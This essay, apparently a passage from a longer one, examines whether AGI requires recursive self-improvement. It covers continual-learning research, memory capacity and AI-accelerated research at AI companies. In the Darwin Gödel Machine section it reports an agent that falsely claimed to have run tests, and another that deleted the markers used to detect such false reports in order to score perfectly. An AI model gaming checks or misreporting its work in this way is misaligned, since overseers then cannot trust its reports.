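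Yudkowsky replied that Christiano hadn't changed his view, but AlphaZero and the deep learning revolution had. He admitted he had made a mistake but disputed what kind. In 2008, he said, he was trying to answer Hanson, who doubted that AI could improve very quickly, and he picked the most interesting way it might. He missed that Hanson could be wrong sooner and "in a more boring way", by people "throwing 10,000 TPUs at something and actually getting progress". (TPUs are Google's AI chips.) He compared this to a company that worries about serving a million users and then fails because it can't hire programmers, even though its theory of serving a million users may have been perfectly good.

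Ngo thought this distinction was mostly semantic. In his view, the old argument had an unstated premise that nothing else would come first and make it less relevant. If that premise is false, the argument is wrong too. Yudkowsky granted the point and said people should learn to state such premises explicitly.

He then said he had always presented recursive self-improvement as a way for AGI to go much further once it was already capable, "not the way AI would scale to human-level generality."

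Some of what he wrote is hard to reconcile with that. In a chat that September, Yudkowsky said he could now imagine people scaling a system up to "interesting human+ levels" without recursive self-improvement or other old tricks "that I thought would be necessary". He may have meant necessary for going beyond human level, or for doing so quickly, and either would be consistent with what he told Ngo. His plans from 1999 to 2002 are less consistent with it, because they relied on self-improvement to bring the AI up to human level, even if he never called it the only way. The word "always" seems fair for the 2008 debate but too strong for the years before it.

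Yudkowsky didn't think GPT-3 was the road to AGI either. When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed it, he called it some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had helped lead the work on it. But he also said in the September chat that GPT-3 didn't scale with extra computing power as AlphaZero did, and he expected an AGI to look more like MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also learned the rules for itself. (Companies later found ways to get better answers from language models by letting them compute for longer.)

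### Soares on what the argument was for

Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded as the Singularity Institute. By 2022 Soares was tired of hearing Ngo's criticism. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, he and Bensinger tried to explain why MIRI had talked about the subject so much.

Soares and Bensinger answer that recursive self-improvement was an argument against views other people held. When Soares joined the field in 2013–14, the usual claims were that AGI was impossible, would not exceed humans by much, or would naturally be good. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing at its old rate even after AGI could help with the research. Hanson thought the power lay in culture, so no single machine could get far ahead of everyone else. According to Soares and Bensinger, the argument's important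 conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI would quickly rise to heights that "leave humans in the dust", and never that people should expect a seed AI.

They concede that people might "fumble their way to AGI" with dramatic abilities before it does much self-improvement, and they call this the big change of the past decade. They add that self-improvement could still matter early on, if people can get the first general reasoners to work on their own architecture and this gives a large boost.

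They also explain why seed AI had once looked like the most promising approach. In 2003 deep learning didn't work, and neither did much else, so it was reasonable to think that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Anyone who understood it could write a small, clean program and let it improve itself. Researchers didn't gain much of that understanding, but they found that fairly crude methods with a lot of computing power produced a lot of intelligence anyway. In January 2015 Soares put the chance that deep learning would go all the way to AGI somewhere between 10% and 40%. He accepts that MIRI was slow to see how far it might go, especially compared with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

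One part of the defence seems weaker. Soares and Bensinger regard AlphaZero as a vindication, because the old argument was that AI could far exceed humans and AlphaZero did. Its success is evidence against the view that machines would stall near human level. But AlphaZero got there without redesigning itself, so it supports the argument's conclusion but provides very little evidence about the mechanism.

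A commenter on the post disputed its history, saying that the Singularity Institute had intended to build a seed AI as well as use the idea to make a point about the distant future. The commenter cited the institute's website from about 2006. At the 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky jokingly called the institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". *Seed AI*, a reference entry, also lists it among the organisations pursuing seed AI.

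Yudkowsky's own papers confirm that the commenter is right about the plan. Soares and Bensinger say seed AI was Yudkowsky's "top guess" before deep learning, but they deny that this explains why he talked about recursive self-improvement so much around 2008. These claims can both be true, since he spent several years planning a machine and several more arguing with economists. The concession matters more than the plan for the question of necessity, because it comes from the people who had invested most in the other route.

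### Could a trained network be a seed AI?

The debate continued on internet forums in 2023, where one writer argued that the idea of seed AI hardly applies to deep learning. A seed AI must be able to understand and rewrite its own source code. A large network is produced by a search through possible weights. It has few clearly separate parts, and nobody, including the network itself, can look through it for a badly written function. The writer expected AI to have transformed the world before it could take apart something that complicated.

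The best reply was that the source code of a deep learning system is the code that defines the architecture, collects the data, runs the training and puts the finished network to use. The weights are more like a compiler's output, which hardly anyone reads. An AI could notice that the training text contains thousands of duplicate pages and write a filter to remove them. The next network would be better, without the AI or anyone else having to understand the weights.

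That is successor-building, and it seems much more feasible than the self-redesign Yudkowsky had planned. Someone else suggested that an AI might still learn to edit weights directly by predicting the results, as AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein. The first writer doubted this because the AI couldn't tell which edits help without running the network on real examples, which is more or less what training already does.

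The writer also argued, as a fallback, that better code wouldn't gain much. By Kaplan's formula, halving a model's prediction error takes about 9,000 times as many weights, and the writer thought no clever programming would change the general shape of that curve. One good answer is that a small drop in error can matter a great deal on long tasks. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 50 steps without a mistake in 8% of attempts, compared with 61% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. Another good answer is that people learn from far fewer words than GPT-3 did. A thirteen-year-old has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, and GPT-3 trained on roughly two thousand times as many. So a much better way of learning exists, even if no one knows how to program it.

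Cost is a more serious obstacle. One participant estimated that each trial of a new design would need a model at least twice the size of Meta's LLaMA, which has 65 billion weights, and would cost $2 million or more. The same participant expected that finding a decent AGI design would take several thousand trials, and three thousand would cost at least $6 billion. A seed AI could have avoided this expense by rewriting a line of its code and running itself again.

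*AI self-improvement is possible* (2023) argues that the human example doesn't favour fixed designs at all. Human children learn to walk more slowly than other young animals, and have the longest childhoods. Human reactions are about as quick as those of other animals our size, so the delay can't come from deeper networks. Better learning designs don't usually start more slowly either, since exceptionally clever adults tended to be clever children. The post concludes that people must use some kind of self-improvement where most animals use plain trial and error, and that this is how they reach human level. Its example is a man learning a new game, who gets better quickly when someone tells him to pretend it's a game he already knows. The post's guess is that a machine could reach human level this way in somewhere between five minutes and a day.

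This argument works by elimination, but it doesn't rule out enough alternatives. A commenter pointed out that human babies are born with unusually unfinished brains because a larger head would not fit through the birth canal. Children also have far more culture to absorb than foals do. Even if the post is right about the mechanism, children inherit it, as they inherit the timetable of brain growth, and engineers could build it into a fixed design. The post claims only that self-improvement from below human level is *possible*.

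### Who did the redesigning

Design still mattered. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated in 2020 that better methods had cut the computing power needed to train a network to a given standard of image recognition by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. GPT-2 and GPT-3 both depended on the transformer, a network design that eight researchers, most of them at Google, published in 2017. AlphaZero used a technique that a team at Microsoft had published in 2015 for training very deep networks. People did the extensive redesign these systems needed, much as the experimenter was to do for Turing's child machine.

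Neither system was a human-level AGI or very close to one, so their abilities don't show that training run by people can get there. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with a few examples in its prompt, compared with 89.8 for people, and on one of the tests (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) it did no better than chance. Early progress in learning can also stop, as it did for the chimpanzee Viki. Someone who thinks AGI needs recursive self-improvement in practice can therefore argue that people have done only the easier part of the work.

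That reply is consistent, but it is a partial concession. In the seed AI plan, self-improvement was supposed to become useful early, while the machine was still crude and people were stuck. By 2020 there was a crude machine with some skill at almost everything people write about, but its makers weren't stuck, because they could use a formula to predict how a larger one would perform.

But the formula covered only what a network learns in training. After OpenAI trained GPT-3, its weights stayed fixed while people used it. A user could teach it a new word in the prompt, and it would use the word correctly until the definition was no longer in its 2,048-token context window.

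## 2023–2026: can a system of fixed size keep learning?

A new employee who hears on Monday that a customer hates phone calls will usually remember it on Friday, but a language model with fixed weights, like GPT-3, can use the remark on Friday only if someone puts it back in the prompt. This difference supports one argument that recursive self-improvement is necessary for AGI. According to that argument, people keep learning all their lives, while a network of fixed size must eventually fill up, so an AGI would have to be able to grow.

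The argument confuses fixed weights with fixed size. A model whose weights never change learns nothing lasting, however large it is, but a company could in principle keep training it. Companies don't, for reasons that have little to do with the model's capacity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) explains that training a finished network on new data usually has too much effect or too little. Developers therefore tend to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which may cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) adds that every change to the weights also requires a new round of evaluation and safety testing.

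Training that never stops causes two faults, forgetting and loss of plasticity.

### Forgetting

Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and two weights, and computes

output = a × x + b × y

1. It learns a first task, in which the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 2. Training leaves it with a = 1 and b = 1.
2. Engineers then train it only on a second task, in which the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. Gradient descent raises a to 3. It leaves b alone, because b multiplies an input of zero and so has no effect on the error.
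3. The engineers go back to the first task. The output is now 3 + 1 = 4, and the network has lost what it knew.

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network sums that included a one, such as 1 + 4, and then sums that included a two. It forgot how to do the first set almost as soon as it began learning the second, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

The two-weight network could have handled both tasks with a = 3 and b = −1, but nothing in the second task pushed b towards −1. Mixing in examples from the first task would have done so. This remedy, called replay, works well if the engineers have kept the old data and can afford to train on it again. Another remedy is to limit changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, but a network with many protected weights is slow to learn anything new.

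*Nested Learning* (2025) treats forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to discard some information to make room for more. That must be true of a full network, but a network can also forget when it has plenty of unused capacity, and in that case adding weights won't by itself prevent forgetting.

### Loss of plasticity

The other fault affects new learning. A typical unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. Suppose a unit has one input that always lies between 0 and 1, and starts out computing 0.5 × input + 0.1. Training on a long run of tasks shifts this to −0.2 × input − 0.1. The total is now negative for every possible input, so the unit always passes on zero. It would still pass on zero after a small change to its weights, so the slope of the error with respect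 to those weights is zero, and gradient descent no longer changes them.

Other units become near copies of one another, and some weights get very large. After a thousand tasks, a network has much less variety to build on than a new one, which has small random weights and many different units.

To measure the effect, Dohare and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two of its 1,000 categories apart, such as cats and houses, which gives about half a million possible tasks. For each task, the network went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and then sorted 200 new ones. The tasks don't get harder, so falling scores mean the network is getting worse at learning.

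On early tasks the networks got up to 88% right, but by the 2,000th task they did no better than a linear network, which has no hidden units. A simulated ant learning to walk showed a similar decline, even though the floor stayed the same. Its walking improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed on every attempt.

Making the networks larger helped only a little. Dohare and colleagues tested networks with 100 to 10,000 units per layer on handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled in a new way for each task. The small networks lost the most ability to learn, but even the largest lost some.

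Their remedy keeps the network the same size and recycles its idle parts:

1. After every training step, give each hidden unit a score for how much it contributes:

   new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (size of its output) × (total size of its outgoing weights)

2. Every so often, find the unit with the lowest score, ignoring units that are too new to judge.
3. Give it random incoming weights, as if training were just beginning, and set its outgoing weights to zero so that it can't disturb what the network already does.
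4. Leave it alone for a set number of steps, so that it has time to become useful.

The resets can be rare. In one experiment, a network was trained on 100 kinds of picture, five at a time. Without resets, it ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all of them. With about one reset every 200 steps in a layer of 512 units, the gap disappeared. The output layer did grow, because it needs one unit for each label. On the photograph pairs, a simple penalty on large weights was enough to keep a network improving for at least 5,000 tasks.

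This is learning within a fixed design, since people wrote the reset rule and it never changes. It is good evidence that a network doesn't have to grow to stay able to learn, but weaker evidence about whether the network remembers what it learned. Only the current task counted in the pairs test, and the old pictures stayed in the training set in the test with 100 kinds of picture. The networks were also small, because a systematic study of this kind on large language models would have cost far too much.

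### Networks that grow

Some networks add parts to themselves as they train. In cascade-correlation, a method Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere published in 1990, training begins with no hidden units. When the error stops falling, the method trains a new unit to respond where the remaining error is large, permanently fixes its incoming weights, and continues. On a standard puzzle, telling apart the points of two interlocking spirals, it built networks with about 15 hidden units on average, without anyone having to guess that number beforehand.

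Progressive networks, which Andrei Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2016, add a new network for each task. The earlier networks stay frozen, so the system can't forget what it has learned. The newest network can use the earlier ones' results through extra connections, so the system may learn a new video game faster after learning others.

But the number of connections grows faster than the number of tasks. If linking two of these networks takes as many weights as one network contains, ten tasks need 55 times the weights of one task, and a hundred tasks need 5,050 times as many. Something also has to tell the system which task it is facing. Rusu and colleagues found that later additions used less and less of their new capacity, which means much of it was wasted.

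Both methods grow the system's capacity, and people write the rule that determines when and how parts are added, much as genes control the timing of a child's brain development. So even if growth turned out to be necessary, that wouldn't make recursive self-improvement necessary. Building the system at its final size and leaving part of it idle wouldn't work for an endless series of tasks, but a human lifetime contains a finite number of them.

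### A world that is always larger

In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, one of Dohare's co-authors, argued that no size would ever be enough. Their "big world hypothesis" is that in most problems that matter, the learner is vastly smaller than the world. It can't store the right action for every situation, so it has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on where it is and what it is doing. More computing power doesn't remove the difficulty, because the world contains other computers that also get more powerful, and better sensors bring in more detail to make sense of. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) puts the idea in mathematical form, with a learner that is part of its own environment and is therefore limited whatever its capacity.

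The hypothesis supports continual learning but gives rather little support to growth, because a network that doubled in size would still be far too small to represent the whole world. Similarly, a courier whose notebook holds twenty addresses, in a city with a million, does best to rewrite it whenever the round changes. Room for forty would help, but the courier would still have to rewrite it. Human-level AI does not have to overcome this limit, because it only has to match people, who have it too.

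### How much a person remembers, and how much a network can hold

Estimates of how much people learn can help estimate how soon a large network would fill up if it learned as a person does. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimates in several ways that an adult has learned and retained around a billion bits. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes one of the methods. Landauer used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and later answered questions about it. To correct for lucky guesses, he compared their scores with those of people who had never seen or heard the material, then divided the difference by the time spent studying. People retained close to two bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate, a person learning 16 hours a day for 70 years would take in about 2.9 billion bits. Merkle thought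 the estimate was good to within a factor of ten or so.

*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimated that an adult's knowledge of English takes about 12.5 million bits. Word meanings account for nearly all of this, and grammar for only about 700 bits.

The capacity of networks is easier to measure. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of random symbols. These strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers added strings until the total amount memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had found 2 bits per weight in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), using invented facts shown to each model 1,000 times. *How Large Must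 a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight for models that memorised random labels.

| Measurement | Bits per weight | Capacity of a trillion weights | Weights needed for a billion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.6 trillion bits | 280 million |
| *Physics of Language Models* | 2 | 2 trillion bits | 500 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 0.8 trillion bits | 1.25 billion |

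Some models have had more than a trillion weights since 2021. By any of these figures, such a model could store hundreds or thousands of times what Landauer thought a person remembers. But this extrapolates a long way, because the largest model in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities has under 7 million weights.

A model also already holds information when it is released. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, so anything it learned later would probably have to displace something else. But a billion bits is less than 0.03% of what a trillion weights could hold, so a system of that size would have to give up little to make room for them. The difficulty would be giving up the right things, which is the problem of forgetting again.

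The comparison leaves out much of human learning. Landauer's experiments tested what people could recognise or recall, and Merkle points out that they didn't measure the learning of skills such as riding a bicycle. Estimates of the brain's capacity based on synapses, the connections between neurons, are far larger. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) looked at pairs of synapses in a rat's brain that joined the same two cells and so had the same history. The paired synapses were so similar in size that a synapse must be able to take about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough to store 4.7 bits. Merkle cites estimates of 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses in a human brain. At 4.7 bits each, they would hold between 13 and 1,300 times as much as a trillion weights at 3.6 bits each.

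The truth could lie almost anywhere in between. Merkle objected that the brain is highly redundant, and that a synapse may exist without adding anything to memory. Landauer, however, speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because they have much more hardware than the facts require. If he was right, a machine might also need a lot of spare capacity to use a billion bits as well as we do.

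GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion weights, could hold around 5 billion bits at 3.6 bits per weight, several times Landauer's low estimate for a person. It was nowhere near human level, so a lack of storage can't have been its main limitation. If the high estimates are right, a trillion weights may be too few, but engineers can build a larger network before they train it. That network would be expensive, and its size would still be fixed.

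### Ways of learning after release

By 2026 researchers had several ways to let a language model learn from new material, including having it write its own lessons. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 7 billion weights a short passage and asked it to list the passage's implications. They then trained the model on those notes using a standard procedure and asked it questions without showing it the passage again. The model answered 32.7% of questions correctly before training, 33.5% after training on the passage alone, and 39.7% after training on its own notes. They then rewarded the model for notes that led to better answers, and it reached 47.0%, slightly better than with notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

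*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that in a system called SEAL, the model supplies only training data and a few settings, while a fixed procedure updates the model. SEAL therefore falls short of redesigning itself. It also forgets. Its scores on earlier passages gradually fell as it took in new ones.

*Nested Learning* proposes a network called Hope, whose parts change at different speeds. The fast parts adapt to the current input, and the slow parts store longer-lasting knowledge. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) argues that this approach isn't enough for robust continual learning, because it strengthens only the memories the network happens to retrieve, and only in the context of the text it is processing at the time. The paper proposes a second, sleep-like phase, when the network is not in use, to integrate new memories with older knowledge.

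The simplest approach is to leave the weights unchanged and give the model more text to read. By 2024 some models could take in a million tokens at once, nearly 500 times GPT-3's limit. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about five weeks of what a child hears and reads. The usual design compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text quadruples the number of comparisons. When the text exceeds the limit, the system has to summarise it, and Tablan and colleagues cite a finding by Zahn and Chana that summarising can lose 60% of the facts.

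The system can also keep notes outside the model and look them up. Tablan and colleagues tested this on a simulated bank, where an AI agent dealt with 97 customer problems, each of them four times. The agent could always search about 700 bank policy documents, and after each conversation it also wrote itself a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that". It succeeded 1.6 times as often as an agent without notes when it was told only whether it had passed or failed, and 2.6 times as often when it also saw the correct steps after a failure. With such corrections, the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model also did better with the other's notes than with none.

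| Method | What changes | Kind of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written lessons (SEAL) | The weights | Learning within a fixed design, though the model picks a few settings |
| Parts with different speeds (Hope) | The weights, and partly how they update | Mostly learning within a fixed design, with some self-redesign inside limits that people set |
| A sleep phase | The weights | Learning within a fixed design if the network stays the same size, otherwise capacity growth as well |
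| Longer context | The text in front of the model | Learning within a fixed design, but temporary; capacity growth when engineers extend the limit |
| External notes | The stored text | Capacity growth if the notes count as part of the system, otherwise learning within a fixed design |

### Are notes enough?

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) argues that stronger fixed models won't be enough to reach AGI, which requires systems that keep improving after release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the same case in June 2025, using the example of learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into it, hearing the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that each pupil got only one try, and the teacher then wrote notes on what went wrong for the next pupil to read. However good the notes were, no beginner could play jazz at the first attempt. Patel thought that people who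 use language models are in much the same position as that teacher.

Tablan and colleagues conclude instead that a frozen model with a good external memory can learn continually from ordinary feedback. Frozen models can also do very long jobs. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026 AI had translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. At ten tokens a line, the program is about five times what fits in a million-token context, so most of the work must have been in files at any given moment. A machine can also copy its notes to a thousand other machines in seconds.

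The evidence for notes is weaker than the ratios suggest. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system they tested. Each problem appeared four times, so the test mainly shows that an agent does better on a problem it has seen before. Without notes, the weaker model never solved 84 of the 97 problems. With corrections, it solved 22 of those but never solved the other 62, even though it could see the correct steps after each failure. A machine with fixed weights can be universal in theory, given enough external memory, but a stored rule helps only if the model can find and apply it.

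Notes seem to work for facts and explicit rules, but Patel's objection still holds for skills that are hard to write down. If those skills turn out to require changes to the weights, somebody will have to find a way to make them without erasing old knowledge or the ability to learn more. People designed the methods proposed so far, and most of these keep the network the same size. A fair test would go far beyond four attempts at the same bank problem. It would give a system a real job for a year, alongside a new employee, and compare how much each improved.

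## 2023–2026: AI doing AI research, and whether AGI depends on it

By 2026, AI systems were writing much of the code at the companies trying to build AGI. This allows a weaker version of the claim that recursive self-improvement is necessary. Perhaps a machine of fixed design can reach human level, as the argument from humans suggests, but people won't find that design in a reasonable time without AI's help.

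### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine that Zhang and colleagues built in 2025 tests its changes instead of proving their value in advance, as the original Gödel machine had to. It starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, which at first holds only the original.
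2. A language model reads the records of problems that this agent failed and suggests one change to the agent's program.
3. The agent makes the change in a copy of its own program.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The system favours agents that score well and agents that it has rarely picked before. It gives each one the weight

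1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of offspring)

Suppose agent A solves 50% of the problems and has nine offspring, while agent B solves 30% and has none. A's weight is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and B's is about 0.12, so the system is more than twice as likely to build on B as on A. The system sometimes builds on weaker agents because a change that looks poor at first may make a better one possible later. A version that always built on the latest agent did much worse.

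After 80 rounds, the best agent fixed 50% of a set of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original. In a separate run on exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better ways to view and edit files, and had started writing several solutions to a problem and choosing between them.

The language model's weights never changed, though. In the same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and reported that it solved about 72% of a similar set of faults using two simple tools. The sets weren't identical, but the new model seems to have brought a larger gain than 80 rounds of self-editing did.

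To test whether the improvement was recursive, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes. That version also improved, but by less, so the improved agents probably were better at improving agents. This is evidence of a small self-improvement loop, which works partly because the test and the task are so alike. An agent that gets better at fixing software is likely to get better at fixing its own software, but there is no reason to expect this of an agent that gets better at French.

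The system also had the same fault as Eurisko. One agent reported that it had run tests when it hadn't. When the researchers set the system to reduce such reports, an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false reports.

### AlphaEvolve and the next Gemini

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve the same month. A person gives it a program, marks the parts it may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. Gemini models propose edits, the scoring program tests each new version, and the system puts some of the best and most varied versions into later prompts.

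One of AlphaEvolve's results is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 tables of numbers with 48 multiplications, which also works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 tables with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 7 × 7 = 49.

It also sped up Gemini's own training by finding a better way to divide up a large multiplication, which made that operation 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. A scheduling rule it wrote recovered, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

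| | What the system changed | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's program, including its tools and working methods | The model's weights, the rules of the archive, the tests |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of programs that people chose, some of them used to train Gemini | The weights of the models proposing edits, the scoring programs, the search procedure |

AlphaEvolve's contribution to Gemini is a small example of an AI helping to build its successor. A 1% time saving shortens a 100-day training run by one day. The process would become recursive only if the saved day made the next Gemini better at finding savings, and there is little reason to think it would. DeepMind's researchers called the gains moderate and said each cycle took months.

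Both systems also depend on a score that a computer can calculate. People decided what was worth scoring.

### What AI companies report about their own research

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the post "When AI builds itself" that its language model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Its researchers were also producing about eight times as much code as before. That doesn't make their research eight times as fast, because they also read, argue and wait for experiments.

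METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies what AI systems can do, tried to work out what the eightfold increase in code implies. The answer depends on whether extra code can replace other work. In one case that METR (2026) considered, it mostly can't, so researchers have no use for more code unless the rest of their work keeps up. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding at least 23 times as fast. They would spend about a third as long on coding as before (8/23), use the time saved for other work, and get about 2.75 times as much done overall. In the opposite case, code is a good substitute for other work, so researchers would spend nearly twice as long coding and write only 4.2 times as much code per hour.

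Anthropic published a more direct measure in September. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and engineering in August, up from less than 1% in February. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that people still supervised this work. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

OpenAI's post "Research acceleration", also from September, announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI next aims to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning itself, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

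These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much sooner the results arrive. People's own estimates of the time saved can be badly wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards thought it had made them about 20% faster. A second trial, with 10 of those programmers and 47 new ones, missed some programmers and tasks as AI use spread. METR (2026) warned that the true gain among those it missed could be much higher than the gain it measured.

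### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and published their findings on November 5. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, and data on how much employees used AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people.

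Their main public measure is an index that combines many tests into a single score. METR plotted each Anthropic model's score by date and found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on everything it saw, METR judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise it.

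The slope depends on which models the analysis includes. Anthropic's technical report on a small model, Haiku 5.5, had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. With models from every developer, the figure falls to 1.4. METR said this may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

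The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, for a different reason. Mythos, one of the models on the line, came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a jump that doesn't repeat. If scores used to rise 10 points a year and then rose 19, but five of those points came from a single jump, the underlying rate would be 14 a year, or 1.4 times the earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi thinks this kind of reading was possible when people could see only the public models, but that the scores of the unreleased ones rule it out. Three later models provide little data for judging a slope, so Ord's point still has some force.

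| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| The same data with other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Ord, allowing for one large training run | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3–3) |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress went from one unit a year to two, and AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra unit. Without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 units a year, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). METR called the 80% very uncertain and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

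The evidence outsiders can examine is fairly indirect. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that none of these would explain why it lasted. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model also said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for an earlier model. Infobae notes that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

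Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and METR wrote that the company removed a majority of the most informative evidence. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. METR in turn relied on Anthropic for access, which some critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) see as a threat to its independence.

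Anthropic's statements have moved in the same direction as METR's. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI allows roughly two years of progress in one year, and in August it reported that its models were below this. METR reviewed a private version of that report and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning line. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might soon meet the main threshold, and Rodriguez says that a later filing reports that it has done so.

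### Could more computing power explain it?

METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute does not explain the faster progress. Anthropic used more training compute every year, but it was already doing so before October 2025, and a steady rate of growth can't explain why progress sped up.

Companies also use a great deal of computing power to run finished models. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that Anthropic now uses this kind of compute for coding, experiment design and data analysis, and that every leading laboratory has expanded it enormously. A company that can run a hundred thousand copies of Claude will get more done than one that can run a thousand, even if the model is no better.

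This is only partly a rival explanation, since the copies would still be doing AI research. But if the doubled pace came from better models, each improvement would help produce the next, as in recursive self-improvement. If it came from running more copies instead, the pace would depend on how much money Anthropic could raise, and progress would stop accelerating when the money ran short. The public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

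### Weak and strong recursion

In the same essay, Ball distinguishes two things people call recursive self-improvement. In *weak recursion*, a technology is an important input in making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the rails for new railways. In *strong recursion*, a technology by itself plans and carries out the development of its successor. He thinks this has never happened, even among people.

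Ball considers METR's findings good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specified them. METR's interviews support his view. Staff said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them, and there were only some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

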